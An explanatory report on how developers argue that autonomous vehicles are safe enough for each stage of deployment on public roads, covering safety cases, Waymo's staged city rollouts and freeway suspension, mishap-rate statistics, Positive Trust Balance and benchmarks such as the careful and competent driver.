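# Safety case arguments for introducing autonomous vehicles onto public roads in stages

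## Safety cases and the stages of introducing driverless cars

An autonomous vehicle (AV) has an automated driving system that does all the driving within stated conditions, so no human has to be ready to take over. Developers introduce AVs onto public roads in stages, starting with a few closely supervised vehicles in a small area and then expanding. Each stage is a period with set limits on fleet size, area, driving conditions and human supervision. To justify each stage, developers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

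Engineers call the stated conditions the operational design domain (ODD). It covers the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which the developer designed the vehicle to drive itself. The *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), in which the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explains a set of new rules, includes the ODD in its definition of an autonomous vehicle. The vehicle must be able to drive within its ODD without a human controlling or monitoring it, or its maker must intend it to. A car that drives itself only on dry city streets can therefore count as an autonomous vehicle. The DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the rules, requires the manufacturer to identify the ODD and certify that the vehicle's design prevents it from driving itself anywhere else.

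A domain can also grow. In November 2025 the DMV approved a larger one for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, the expansion added more of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego and Sacramento, and a new vehicle called the Ojai.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is an assertion about a property of the system or one of its subsystems. Evidence is the factual material at the base of the case, and an argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. A claim that the developer asserts without support is an assumption.

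Suppose a developer wants to run twenty driverless cars in one district, by day. The claim "the service is adequately safe" is too vague for any evidence to support or refute, so the developer first makes it precise, perhaps as a limit on how often the cars will injure someone. The developer then splits it into smaller claims: that the cars detect pedestrians in time, that they stop safely when a sensor fails, and that they never leave the district. Test results and driving logs can directly support or refute these smaller claims. However, a log of good braking on a test track supports a claim about city streets only if there is some reason to think that the track resembles the streets. Bloomfield and colleagues call such a reason a "side claim", which the developer has to justify like any other claim.

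*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) notes that safety for road vehicles means the absence of unreasonable risk. A safety case therefore addresses how much risk remains and whether that amount is acceptable, rather than showing that nothing can go wrong.

In a fixed test, by contrast, someone sets the task and the pass mark in advance, and the vehicle passes or fails. Such tests are useful, and *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how an assessor can lay out a matrix of them. But the paper also quotes a legal requirement that an automated driving system shall cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and no single test can show that a system meets it. Someone has to argue which collisions are foreseeable in the vehicle's operational design domain, and that the chosen scenarios cover that domain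 well enough. The safety case includes the test results as evidence, along with the reasons for thinking the tests were the right ones.

Bloomfield and colleagues favor this approach for AVs because it lets developers use whatever kinds of evidence fit the claim. This flexibility matters when the driving system relies on machine learning and the industry has no validated standard for it. The drawback is that a weak argument can be hard to spot in a long document. The Waymo paper *Assessing a Safety Case*, by Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, therefore proposes going through a case from the bottom up and judging how well each claim is supported.

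A safety case also differs from a fixed test, which a vehicle passes once. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, a safety case has to cover whether the system is trustworthy enough for its first deployment and whether it will stay so as its surroundings change, new threats appear and parts fail. Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) likewise describes the company's assessment as ongoing, with a new review when the company enters a new city or adds a new type of vehicle.

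California now requires a company that wants to deploy AVs to complete a fixed minimum of test miles and to describe a safety case that covers functional safety, the safety of the intended function, artificial intelligence safety, cybersecurity and operational safety.

### The usual stages

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) point out in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that it is common practice to introduce many kinds of new systems on a small scale, observe what happens and then expand. Driverless cars are usually introduced in the following order.

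Testing begins in simulation and on closed tracks. In simulation, the driving software steers a virtual car through virtual traffic, and engineers can rerun a dangerous scene as often as they like. A closed track adds a real vehicle, with its brakes and sensors. Neither puts the public at risk, but both consist mostly of situations the engineers thought to include.

The vehicle then goes onto public roads with a safety driver, a trained person who watches the road and takes over when necessary. The crash record at this stage does not reflect the vehicle's driving alone, because the safety driver prevents some crashes, so developers also look at how often and why the driver stepped in. In July 2026, Waymo's newest vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, was at this stage. Waymo was running it autonomously with a specialist aboard to validate it for driverless use.

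Next the safety driver leaves the vehicle, and the company's own employees are the first passengers. Nobody in the car can now correct the software's mistakes, so other road users are exposed to them. The company then opens a limited public service to a small number of invited outside riders in a small area. In the last step, which has no natural end, the company adds vehicles, neighborhoods, airports, freeways and cities, and each addition is a new stage that needs its own justification.

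Waymo introduced its driverless service in Dallas in stages. In November 2025, Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) announced that driverless operation would begin there in the following weeks, before any public riders were allowed. Public rides began in February 2026. Engadget's *Waymo will start offering robotaxi rides in four more cities* (2026) reported that Waymo was at first admitting only a small number of people who had its app and would invite more on a rolling basis. On August 4, after nearly 150,000 riders, Waymo opened the Dallas service to anyone. It also said it would soon start driverless testing on the city's freeways, which it called the "final step" before taking passengers on them.

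Waymo moved a little faster in later cities. Its *From the road* (2026) announced on July 8 that driverless cars would soon carry employees in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. By September, according to Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026), the public was riding in three of those four, bringing the company's total to 14 cities. The gap between announcing driverless operation and carrying the first public riders was about two months in these cities, compared with about three in Dallas. Waymo's explanation is that the local peculiarities it must adapt to are "becoming fewer with every city". This is itself a claim in the safety-case sense, because it assumes that good driving in one place is evidence about another.

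A company can be at several stages at once, because each stage applies to a particular vehicle on particular roads. In the summer of 2026, Waymo was testing the IONIQ 5 with specialists aboard and preparing employee rides in Denver, while anyone in Nashville could hail a car. *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that the Ojai was starting with select riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. In late October, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Waymo had expanded its service area in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area within a week.

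Stages can also be reversed, as happened with Waymo's freeway driving. Waymo's vehicles had driven on California freeways for years before public freeway rides began in November 2025, according to a company spokesperson cited in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). In May 2026 the company paused freeway driving because several cars had entered sections closed for construction. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported that it was returning to the freeways by late July. On November 5 three of its cars drove into another construction zone, and the next day one tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the company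 then stopped commercial freeway rides in every market and went back to testing with specialists behind the wheel. Its service on city streets was unaffected.

*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study based on interviews at several companies, lists a restricted ODD, more testing and a redesign as possible outcomes besides going forward or back. It found no universal threshold for moving to the next stage. Companies weigh requirements, measurements, benchmarks and engineering judgment together.

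### Mishaps and mishap rates

A safety claim has to name the bad event it is about. Bishop and colleagues call this event a mishap and leave its definition open. It may be a fatal crash, any accident, or a potential accident such as a breach of a set safety limit. The mishap rate is the true frequency of that event, per mile or per trip, in given conditions. A company can only estimate this rate by counting mishaps over some distance, and the count can mislead if the distance is short. For example, a fleet with no mishaps so far has an observed rate of zero, but its true rate is probably higher.

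The choice of mishap largely determines how long it takes to gather evidence. In June 2026 Waymo published an analysis of more than 220 million rider-only miles, meaning miles on public roads with no human driver in the vehicle. The analysis compared Waymo's crash rate with a human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo reported 94 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, a reduction it put at 47 crashes. These figures imply that human drivers would have had about 50 such crashes over those miles, while Waymo had about three. The same calculation works for milder crashes. The table's figure for deaths comes from the US average that Bishop and colleagues quote, roughly one per 100 million miles on all kinds of roads, so it is only a rough guide to city driving.

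| Mishap | Expected from human drivers in 220 million miles | Average distance between mishaps |
|---|---|---|
| Death | about 2 | 100 million miles |
| Crash with serious or fatal injury | about 50 | 4.4 million miles |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | about 370 | 590,000 miles |
| Crash with any reported injury | about 860 | 255,000 miles |

Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week. Human drivers covering that many miles each week would have an injury crash about twice a day, a serious-injury crash about every eight days, and a fatal crash about twice a year. A company with a fleet of that size can therefore find out within weeks whether its cars injure people less often than human drivers do. Finding out whether they kill people less often takes years, and with a fleet a hundredth of the size, even evidence on serious injuries accumulates slowly.

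Near misses can reveal hazards without a crash. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reported that Waymo suspended highway operations and recalled about 4,000 vehicles after 13 incidents involving closed freeway construction zones. According to Waymo, a construction-zone entry in November involved no injuries or collisions, so a record of injury crashes would not have included it.

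It is hard to rely on near misses alone, though it would be convenient. Bishop and colleagues agree that safety engineers would usually want to reason about potential accidents, but they add that engineers may have to use data on serious accidents instead, because those are the events that people report and log. A fall in near misses is also good evidence about deaths only if one knows roughly how often near misses lead to deaths, and nobody knows that at the start for a new kind of driver.

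Assessors also always have more to go on than the driving record. Before seeing the record, an assessor holds a prior belief about the mishap rate, which is a judgment of how probable its different possible values are. For example, the assessor might think there is a 90 percent chance that the vehicle kills less often than human drivers do, and a 10 percent chance that it does not. After seeing the record, the assessor updates this belief by giving more weight to the rates that would have made such a record likely and less to the others. The revised probabilities are called the posterior.

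Developers have only a short driving record when they want to open a driverless service to the public. For most vehicles, California requires at least 50,000 autonomous test miles before a company can apply for permission. Human drivers in the US cover about 2,000 times that distance for each death, on average. A vehicle with ten times their death rate would still have a 99.5 percent chance of completing the 50,000 miles without killing anyone, so a test record with no deaths is very weak evidence that a vehicle is safe.

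Showing from road testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, that an AV type is no deadlier than the average US driver takes 275 million miles without a death. Bishop and colleagues cite this classical calculation and offer a formal method for arguing from less evidence. In practice, only a large driverless fleet can cover that distance, and it must first be allowed onto the road. Each stage therefore needs a decision before the evidence that would settle it exists, because much of that evidence can come only from going ahead.

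## The argument for opening a stage before safety is proven

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, use the term "cyclic dependency" for this need to decide before the evidence is in. The dependency has three premises:

1. A company should put a large fleet on public roads only if it is highly confident that the cars are safe enough.
2. High confidence about rare mishaps, such as deaths, takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.
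3. Only a large fleet on public roads can drive that far.

If all of these hold, nobody can ever justify a large fleet, however safe the cars really are. Anyone who wants to deploy one has to reject or weaken at least one of them.

The premise about fleet size is harder to attack than it looks. A company could test with safety drivers or in simulation, but Strigini points out in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* that 275 million miles of test driving would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Koopman and Wagner add that a company probably could not afford to repeat such a campaign before every software update.

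Simulated miles are much cheaper than road miles, but engineers can simulate only the situations they know about. Koopman and Wagner imagine a developer that simulates 10 billion miles, builds the simulations from 100 million miles of recorded road data, and checks them with 10 million miles of road tests. If there are 50 kinds of deadly situation and each arises once in a billion miles, about 45 of them would never appear in the recorded data. A car that could not handle those 45 would kill someone about every 22 million miles, which is more than four times the death rate with human drivers.

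Another reply to the premise about mileage is that engineers have evidence besides driving. They also know how they built the car, what they checked, and how similar systems have performed. Other industries have relied on such evidence for decades.

### How aviation and nuclear power met the same limit

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) studies systems whose reliability requirements are too strict for any affordable test to confirm. Its best-known example is the rule that critical systems in airliners must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation (10⁻⁹ per hour). A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met this requirement would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, so the rule is less extreme than it sounds.

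They also calculated how much a failure-free test should reassure someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

It therefore takes a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years, to show that a system has an even chance of lasting another billion hours without failing. The formula also applies to miles. After 1 million miles without a death, the chance of driving the next 100 million without one is about 1 percent, but the chance for the next 100,000 is about 91 percent. A short record is thus poor evidence about a large fleet's safety over its lifetime but fairly good evidence about a modest next step. Bishop and colleagues base their rule for growing a fleet on this difference.

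Littlewood and Strigini then considered whether other evidence could fill the gap. A developer might point to a method that has produced good software ten times out of ten. If nothing else is known about the method, the chance that it fails the next time is 1/12, or about 8 percent. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the system, which may differ from the real system and its surroundings. Developers can also have separate teams write different versions of a program so that one version catches the other's errors, but the benefit is limited because inputs that are difficult for one version tend to be difficult for the other. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that all this evidence together raises confidence somewhat, but not nearly to the levels that the strictest requirements call for.

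Western aviation regulators responded by allowing an alternative to a statistical demonstration. Bishop and colleagues explain that the 10⁻⁹ requirement still stands, but for design faults the regulators accept evidence that the manufacturer followed good practice, such as the software guideline DO-178C. Littlewood and Strigini described this as adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification". British regulators certified the Airbus A320 although, according to *Design for Validation*, their head of avionics admitted that they could not fully verify its software.

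The good safety record of airliners does not show that good practice is enough by itself. Bishop and colleagues note that aviation also has mandatory reporting and analysis of serious incidents, and that accident rates have fallen continuously over the decades this system has been in place. Process evidence is also weaker for AVs because their key functions rely on machine learning, which makes the mature methods for verifying conventional software less effective.

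The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a case for a computer-based safety system to have two "legs", or separate lines of argument. Parkes (2022) explains both in *Regulatory expectations for justification of COTS devices in the UK*. "Production excellence" means that the makers did every step well, from the first specification to the finished system. "Independent confidence building measures" are separate assessments, including statistical testing, that use different techniques from those used in production and may expose mistakes the makers missed. ONR's guidance, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), made no technical changes to the previous issue, and its next major review is due in December 2026.

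British nuclear guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cite also capped the reliability anyone could claim for safety-critical software at one failure per 10,000 occasions on which it has to act. A plant that needs better protection has to get it from additional, separate safety systems. AV developers do something similar when they add a safety monitor, a simpler subsystem that checks the main driving system and can brake or stop the car. But Strigini points out that a monitor's benefit depends on which dangerous situations the main system gets into, so developers cannot measure that benefit once and count on it in every car.

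### Positive Trust Balance

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that the limits on validating systems that need ultra-high dependability remained after 20 years. They wrote that society could deploy such systems with limited confidence or not deploy them. It could also set a less strict requirement for their early years, as an openly political decision about acceptable risk.

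Koopman and Wagner's Positive Trust Balance is a method for deploying autonomous vehicles without first being highly confident that they are safe. A company must have good reason to expect that its cars are safe enough, but it may still be quite unsure, as long as it commits to reducing the uncertainty once the cars are on the road.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90 percent chance that its cars kill half as often as human drivers, and a 10 percent chance that they kill four times as often. The expected death rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.85 times the human rate, which looks acceptable despite the 10 percent chance of releasing cars four times as deadly as human drivers. Koopman and Wagner's approach has four parts that together are meant to make this risk tolerable.

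The expectation of safety comes from validation, which means doing as much analysis, simulation and testing as practicable. Without that work, the company would be using the public to find out whether its cars are safe. *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022) calls driverless "safety testing" unsafe for a similar reason, and concludes that phased deployment will not work the way its supporters hope. Positive Trust Balance avoids the objection only if the company has solid grounds for its expectation before it removes the safety driver. Koopman and Wagner argue that even a small pilot requires a decision that the cars are safe enough for that scale.

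Engineering rigor gives people a reason to believe the test results. Koopman and Wagner mention a team that trains its machine-learning system, perhaps by accident, on the data it had set aside for safety validation. The system would then score well whether or not it was safe. Without rigor, the company has good scores but little reason to think they carry over to situations outside the tests.

Feedback from operation reduces the uncertainty. The developer tracks safety performance indicators, measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case, and investigates near misses as well as crashes. Koopman and Wagner reject the traditional practice of waiting for a clear pattern of crashes before recalling vehicles. If near misses are much more common than crashes, the developer can find and fix problems faster than people get hurt. Without this feedback, the developer in the example would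 keep adding cars while still facing the 10 percent risk, and might not learn that the cars are dangerous until people had died.

The fourth part, safety culture, affects all the others because the same company runs the tests, follows the engineering process and reports the near misses. Koopman and Wagner warn against justifying a low standard at launch by saying that later updates will fix the bugs. They also warn against skipping well-established practices for ordinary software with the excuse that machine-learning practice is immature. A company with a poor culture can produce all the right documents without doing the work well. Outsiders will find this hard to detect, and Koopman and Wagner offer no test for it. They also give no figure for how confident a company must be at the start.

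Another argument for starting early is that waiting could lead to more road deaths. Strigini cites an estimate by Kalra and Groves, of the RAND Corporation, that introducing AVs soon, when they would prevent 10 percent of road deaths, would save more lives over 30 years than waiting until they would prevent 90 percent. Koopman and Wagner point out that Kalra and Groves assumed perfect knowledge of the cars' safety at launch. A real developer lacks that knowledge, so it has to weigh the lives an early start might save against the chance that its cars are worse than human drivers. A small first stage makes starting early easier to justify, because it limits the harm if the developer is wrong.

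### A worked argument for 50 cars

Suppose a company wants to run 50 driverless cars in one city for six months. If each car drives about 1,000 miles a week, roughly the average for Waymo's fleet, the stage will cover about 1.3 million miles. At the crash rates given earlier, human drivers would have about five injury crashes over that distance, and about a 26 percent chance of at least one crash with a serious or fatal injury.

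If the company's cars were three times as dangerous as human drivers, one would expect 0.9 serious crashes and 0.04 deaths during the stage. A fleet of 4,000 equally dangerous cars would have about 71 serious crashes and three deaths in the same six months.

Bloomfield and colleagues, whose work on safety cases comes from a project called TIGARS, build arguments out of five standard steps. The company could use them as follows:

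- **Concretion** makes a vague claim precise. "The service is safe enough" becomes "the chance of a serious or fatal crash during the stage is at most 26 percent", which matches human drivers. A stricter target is possible, and choosing one is a separate question.
- **Calculation** derives one value from another. Here the limit becomes a rate of at most one such crash per 4.4 million miles.
- **Decomposition** splits the claim into sub-claims about the cars, the staff and the company.
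- **Substitution** carries a claim over from one thing to an equivalent one, such as from the software version the company tested to the slightly newer one it wants to run.
- **Evidence incorporation** attaches a test result or record to the claim it bears on.

The table gives simplified sub-claims for the 50 cars, covering both the launch and the months after it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
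|---|---|---|
| In this area, the cars avoid serious crashes at least as well as human drivers | Collision-avoidance tests; crash rates predicted from simulation and supervised driving | Local cyclists behave differently from the simulated ones |
| The cars drive only in the approved streets, hours and weather | Tests of the software that enforces these limits | Fog forms during a trip and the car does not detect it |
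| If a sensor or computer fails, the car stops somewhere safe | Track tests in which engineers switch parts off | One fault disables both the main system and its backup |
| Staff can quickly help or remove a stranded car | Drills and measured response times | A power cut strands 30 cars at once |
| The software on the road is as safe as the software in the tests | A record of all changes; repeat tests after each one | A fix for one problem causes another |
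| The company will notice a growing danger and stop the fleet in time | Near-miss reports; a rehearsed shutdown | The cars do not log near misses with objects they fail to see |

Some of this evidence resembles what Waymo uses. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) describes twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before approving a new version of its driving system. For collision avoidance, the company compares the system with a model of an unimpaired human driver who is watching the hazard. For severe crashes, it considers how quickly engineers are discovering new dangerous scenarios, since frequent discoveries suggest that many remain unknown. Each review is specific to a fleet size, so an approval for 50 cars would not cover 500. The paper omits the numerical targets, though, and Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to build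 the case for deployment.

Bloomfield and colleagues want safety case writers to seek out doubts like those in the table, which they call defeaters. A defeater can undercut the evidence or rebut the claim. The doubt about cyclists undercuts the simulation results without showing that the cars are unsafe, so the company could record local cyclists and run the simulation again. If a car hit a clearly visible pedestrian in a test, that would count directly against the claim, and the company would have to fix the car or restrict where it drives.

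They also recommend asking how well the evidence would fit the opposite claim. Suppose the company has driven 500,000 miles with safety drivers and had no serious crash. Leaving aside the safety drivers' help, the chance of such a record is 89 percent if the cars are as safe as human drivers and 71 percent if they are three times as dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest trying a measure of support by Kemeny and Oppenheim, which divides the difference between the two probabilities by their sum and runs from −1 to 1. Here it gives (0.89 − 0.71) / (0.89 + 0.71) = 0.11, so the clean record supports the claim only slightly, and most of the support has to come from the other evidence.

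### Why testing with a safety driver needs a different argument

The argument above does not cover the earlier stage, when the same company will have tested its cars with safety drivers. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) also leaves such testing out of its approach to Waymo's driverless safety case. During supervised testing, the software may still be unsafe by itself, so the safety argument has to cover the software and the human together.

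Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, set out what the company must show. The safety driver has to be alert enough to respond in time, and has to handle the failure correctly after taking over. The software's failures must also be of a type and frequency that a human can realistically supervise. The rate of failures that nobody corrects then depends on a product:

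uncorrected failures per mile = software failures per mile × share of failures that the driver does not correct

Drivers miss a larger share of the software's mistakes as those mistakes become rarer, because people lose concentration when nothing happens. If the software makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles and an alert driver misses one in 10,000 of them, one mistake goes uncorrected every million miles. Now suppose the software improves to one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, but the driver grows bored and misses one in 50. One mistake then goes uncorrected every 500,000 miles, so testing has become twice as dangerous even though the software makes dangerous mistakes 100 times less often.

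These numbers are invented, but Koopman and Osyk make the same general point: supervision can become harder as the software matures. A company that relaxes supervision because the software has improved may therefore be doing so just as supervision becomes harder. Its safety case needs evidence about the drivers, such as their training, their shift lengths and how quickly they react to a software mistake, and the company needs to update that evidence as the software changes.

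MITRE (2021), an American research organization, is more pessimistic. It concludes that staged deployment with humans as a backup may not be feasible, because people make poor safety drivers and need time to understand a situation before they can act. It also points out that drivers lack formal training in their automated systems. Although trained specialists also get bored, that is a stronger objection to selling partly automated cars to the public than to testing with specialists.

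### How UL 4600 makes the safety case a living document

UL 4600 is a safety standard for autonomous products. Its current third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard covers how to build and evaluate a safety argument for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it is better suited to the 50 driverless cars than to the supervised tests before them.

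Under UL 4600, as Bishop and colleagues describe it, the developer uses safety performance indicators to update the safety case with feedback from actual operation. Suppose the case for the 50 cars assumes that a car enters a closed road at most once in every 1,000 times it meets one. After two months, the logs show that the cars entered closed roads four times in 1,000 encounters. Nobody has been hurt, but the company can no longer rely on that part of its argument. It has to fix the problem, keep the cars away from roadworks, or explain why the higher rate is still acceptable.

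*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats this upkeep after deployment as a requirement for any safety argument about automated vehicles. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lays out a process in which developers use monitoring results to update the system's requirements and test cases as well as the safety case. For the company with the 50 cars, that would mean adding the closed roads from its logs to the scenarios that every later software version must pass.

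Indicators cover only the problems that developers thought to measure. Crash records can also reveal problems that developers did not anticipate, but they accumulate slowly.

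## What counts as safe enough to move to the next stage

Suppose the company with 50 cars now wants to run 500, and promises that the larger fleet will be "at least as safe as human drivers, with 95 percent confidence". This promise combines two choices. "Human drivers" is the yardstick, the level of safety the cars have to reach. "With 95 percent confidence" is part of the form of the claim, which determines what the company has to show while it is still unsure how safe its cars are. The company has to state both, because a strict yardstick can be easier to meet than a lenient one if the form of the claim is more lenient.

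### The yardsticks

The most familiar benchmark is the average human driver, measured by the crash rate of everyone on comparable roads, including drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. "Positive risk balance" is the requirement that AVs do no more harm overall than human drivers. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, credit the idea to a German government ethics commission, which wrote in 2017 that licensing automated systems is justified only if it promises less harm than human driving. German carmakers in particular have relied on it since. People usually state the balance in deaths, but Koopman and Wagner think it should also cover major and minor injuries, and perhaps property damage.

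The death rate for average human driving varies with the source, the country and the type of road. Koopman and Widen quote about one death per 74 million miles in the US and one per 192 million in the UK, so a car that only matched American drivers would kill people about 2.6 times as often per mile as British drivers do. Bishop and colleagues give a lower US rate of roughly one death per 100 million miles. Within Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the state's turnpike, so a company that compares its cars with drivers on the wrong roads can make them look far safer than they are.

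The age of the cars in the human baseline also matters. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet with 10 percent fewer deaths than average, entirely because every car has automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The software might even drive worse than a person would in the same car. Such a fleet would pass a comparison with the average driver but fail one with people driving equally modern cars.

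A careful and competent driver is a stricter standard because it excludes drunk and distracted drivers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses this standard. The government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) defines such a driver by behavior rather than crash rate: controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting well with others and adapting to road conditions. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete version, a driver good enough to enter the training program for driving examiners. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) has drafted international rules with the same standard, but its *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it and does not presume that any one approach is better.

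The British government decided against a numerical target. It expects trials and pilots to be too small for statistically significant results in the short to medium term, and crash statistics arrive only after the decision to authorize a vehicle. It reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. That inference needs its own support, because a car might drive impeccably throughout an assessment and still have a rare fault that no careful human has, such as failing to recognize an overturned truck.

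Another benchmark is Waymo's model of an always attentive driver, which Favarò and colleagues call NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". Engineers simulate a situation in which another road user acts dangerously, and check whether the AV avoids the collision, or reduces its severity, at least as well as the model driver would. The comparison does not require millions of miles of driving. However, it covers only conflicts that someone else starts, so it does not measure how often the AV starts them. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, also objects that the model reacts only once a conflict is visible, whereas a good driver slows down among unpredictable pedestrians before anyone steps into the road.

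Road vehicle safety is usually defined as the absence of unreasonable risk, without comparison to any driver. Koopman explains that in the US this definition is applied mainly through recalls, in which a manufacturer has to fix a specific defect. A model that crashes more than others for no identifiable reason would still count as safe enough. So would AVs that all drove like average 18-year-olds, although a city full of them could have more dangerous roads than it does now.

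In practice, regulators judge safety both by the absence of unreasonable risk and by comparison with human drivers. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) found that a UN regulation and the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles both define safety as absence of unreasonable risk but use human driving as the baseline for what is acceptable. According to UN News (2026), the new UN rules also require that vehicles pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human.

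### Three forms of claim

Let r be the AV's unknown mishap rate, h the human rate and m the number of miles in the next stage. The company can make its claim in any of these forms:

- a rate bound with stated confidence: the probability that r ≤ h is at least 95 percent
- a probability of no mishap: the average of e^(−rm), over all the rates the company thinks possible, is at least some target
- an expected number of harms: m times the average of r is at most some limit

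If mishaps happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−rm). In each average, more probable rates get more weight.

Suppose the company's evidence supports a 90 percent chance that its cars have half the human rate of serious or fatal crashes, and a 10 percent chance that they have three times that rate. Their expected rate, as a multiple of the human rate, is

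0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.75

The cars pass the expected harm test because they are expected to have a quarter fewer of these crashes than human drivers. They fail the 95 percent confidence test because the company is only 90 percent sure that they are at least as safe as human drivers. They would still fail it if the test allowed twice the human crash rate.

The probability of no mishap depends on the size of the stage. The table gives the results for 50 cars over six months, or about 1.3 million miles.

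| | Human drivers | AVs, if safer | AVs, if more dangerous | AVs, weighted 90:10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected serious or fatal crashes | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| Chance of no such crash | 74% | 86% | 41% | 82% |

The AVs have an 82 percent chance of driving this distance without a serious crash, compared with 74 percent for human drivers. They would therefore meet a target of matching human drivers, but neither would meet a target of 90 percent. The company could still meet the 90 percent target by running 25 cars instead of 50.

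With these two possible rates, the cars pass the expected-harm test if the chance of the dangerous rate is at most 20 percent, but they pass the confidence test only if it is at most 5 percent. Two people who agree on the evidence and the safety benchmark can therefore still disagree about opening the next stage when that chance is between 5 and 20 percent.

The confidence test ignores how bad the bad case is, so the company would fail whether its cars might be 10 percent more dangerous than human drivers or 30 times as dangerous. Expected harm accounts for this, but the result can depend on a guess about an unlikely case. If the dangerous rate were six times the human rate instead of three, the expected rate would be 1.05 times the human rate and the cars would fail. A company with a short driving record has little evidence for choosing between three and six.

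The probability of no mishap does not distinguish one crash from 70, so it can make a large and risky stage look good. Suppose the dangerous rate had a 25 percent chance of being the true one, and the same multiples applied to deaths. A fleet of 4,000 cars would then be expected to kill 12.5 percent more people than human drivers over six months. Yet its chance of killing nobody would be 46 percent, compared with 35 percent for human drivers, because the cars would still most likely be safe. This form of claim suits small stages, in which even one mishap is unlikely.

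### How a small stage limits the harm

If a company cannot rule out that its cars are much more dangerous than human drivers, it can set a limit on the harm and then choose a fleet size that stays within it. Fifty dangerous cars do far less harm than 4,000. At three times the human crash rate, 50 cars would cause about 0.6 more serious or fatal crashes in six months than human drivers would over the same distance. To keep that excess below one crash, the company could run about 85 cars for six months.

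The company would probably discover the problem sooner than that. If injury crashes of all kinds follow the same pattern, 50 dangerous cars would have about 15 in six months, while 50 safe ones would have two or three. It could stop the fleet once the count was clearly too high.

A small fleet also limits the damage from problems that affect every car at once. Koopman and Widen mention a power cut that disables traffic signals and a bad software update that could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdraws it. The calculations above understate this danger because they assume that crashes are independent.

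But the limit applies only to a single stage. Eighty consecutive stages of 50 cars would expose the public to as much driving as one stage of 4,000 cars. The total harm stays small only if the company examines the results of each stage before starting the next and is willing to stop.

### The cost of waiting

A company or regulator that judges by expected harm can also count the lives an early start might save later. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, whose estimate Strigini cites, built a model for this purpose, described in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017). The user supplies all the assumptions: how much people drive, how quickly ordinary cars become safer, when AVs arrive and how fast they spread, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade old ones. The model then calculates the number of road deaths each year with and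 without AVs.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios. In the first, Americans can buy AVs in 2020 that are 10 percent safer than the average human driver. The cars become about 90 percent safer by 2035, account for 80 percent of all miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators wait for nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. People adopt these cars faster, so they account for 80 percent of miles after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

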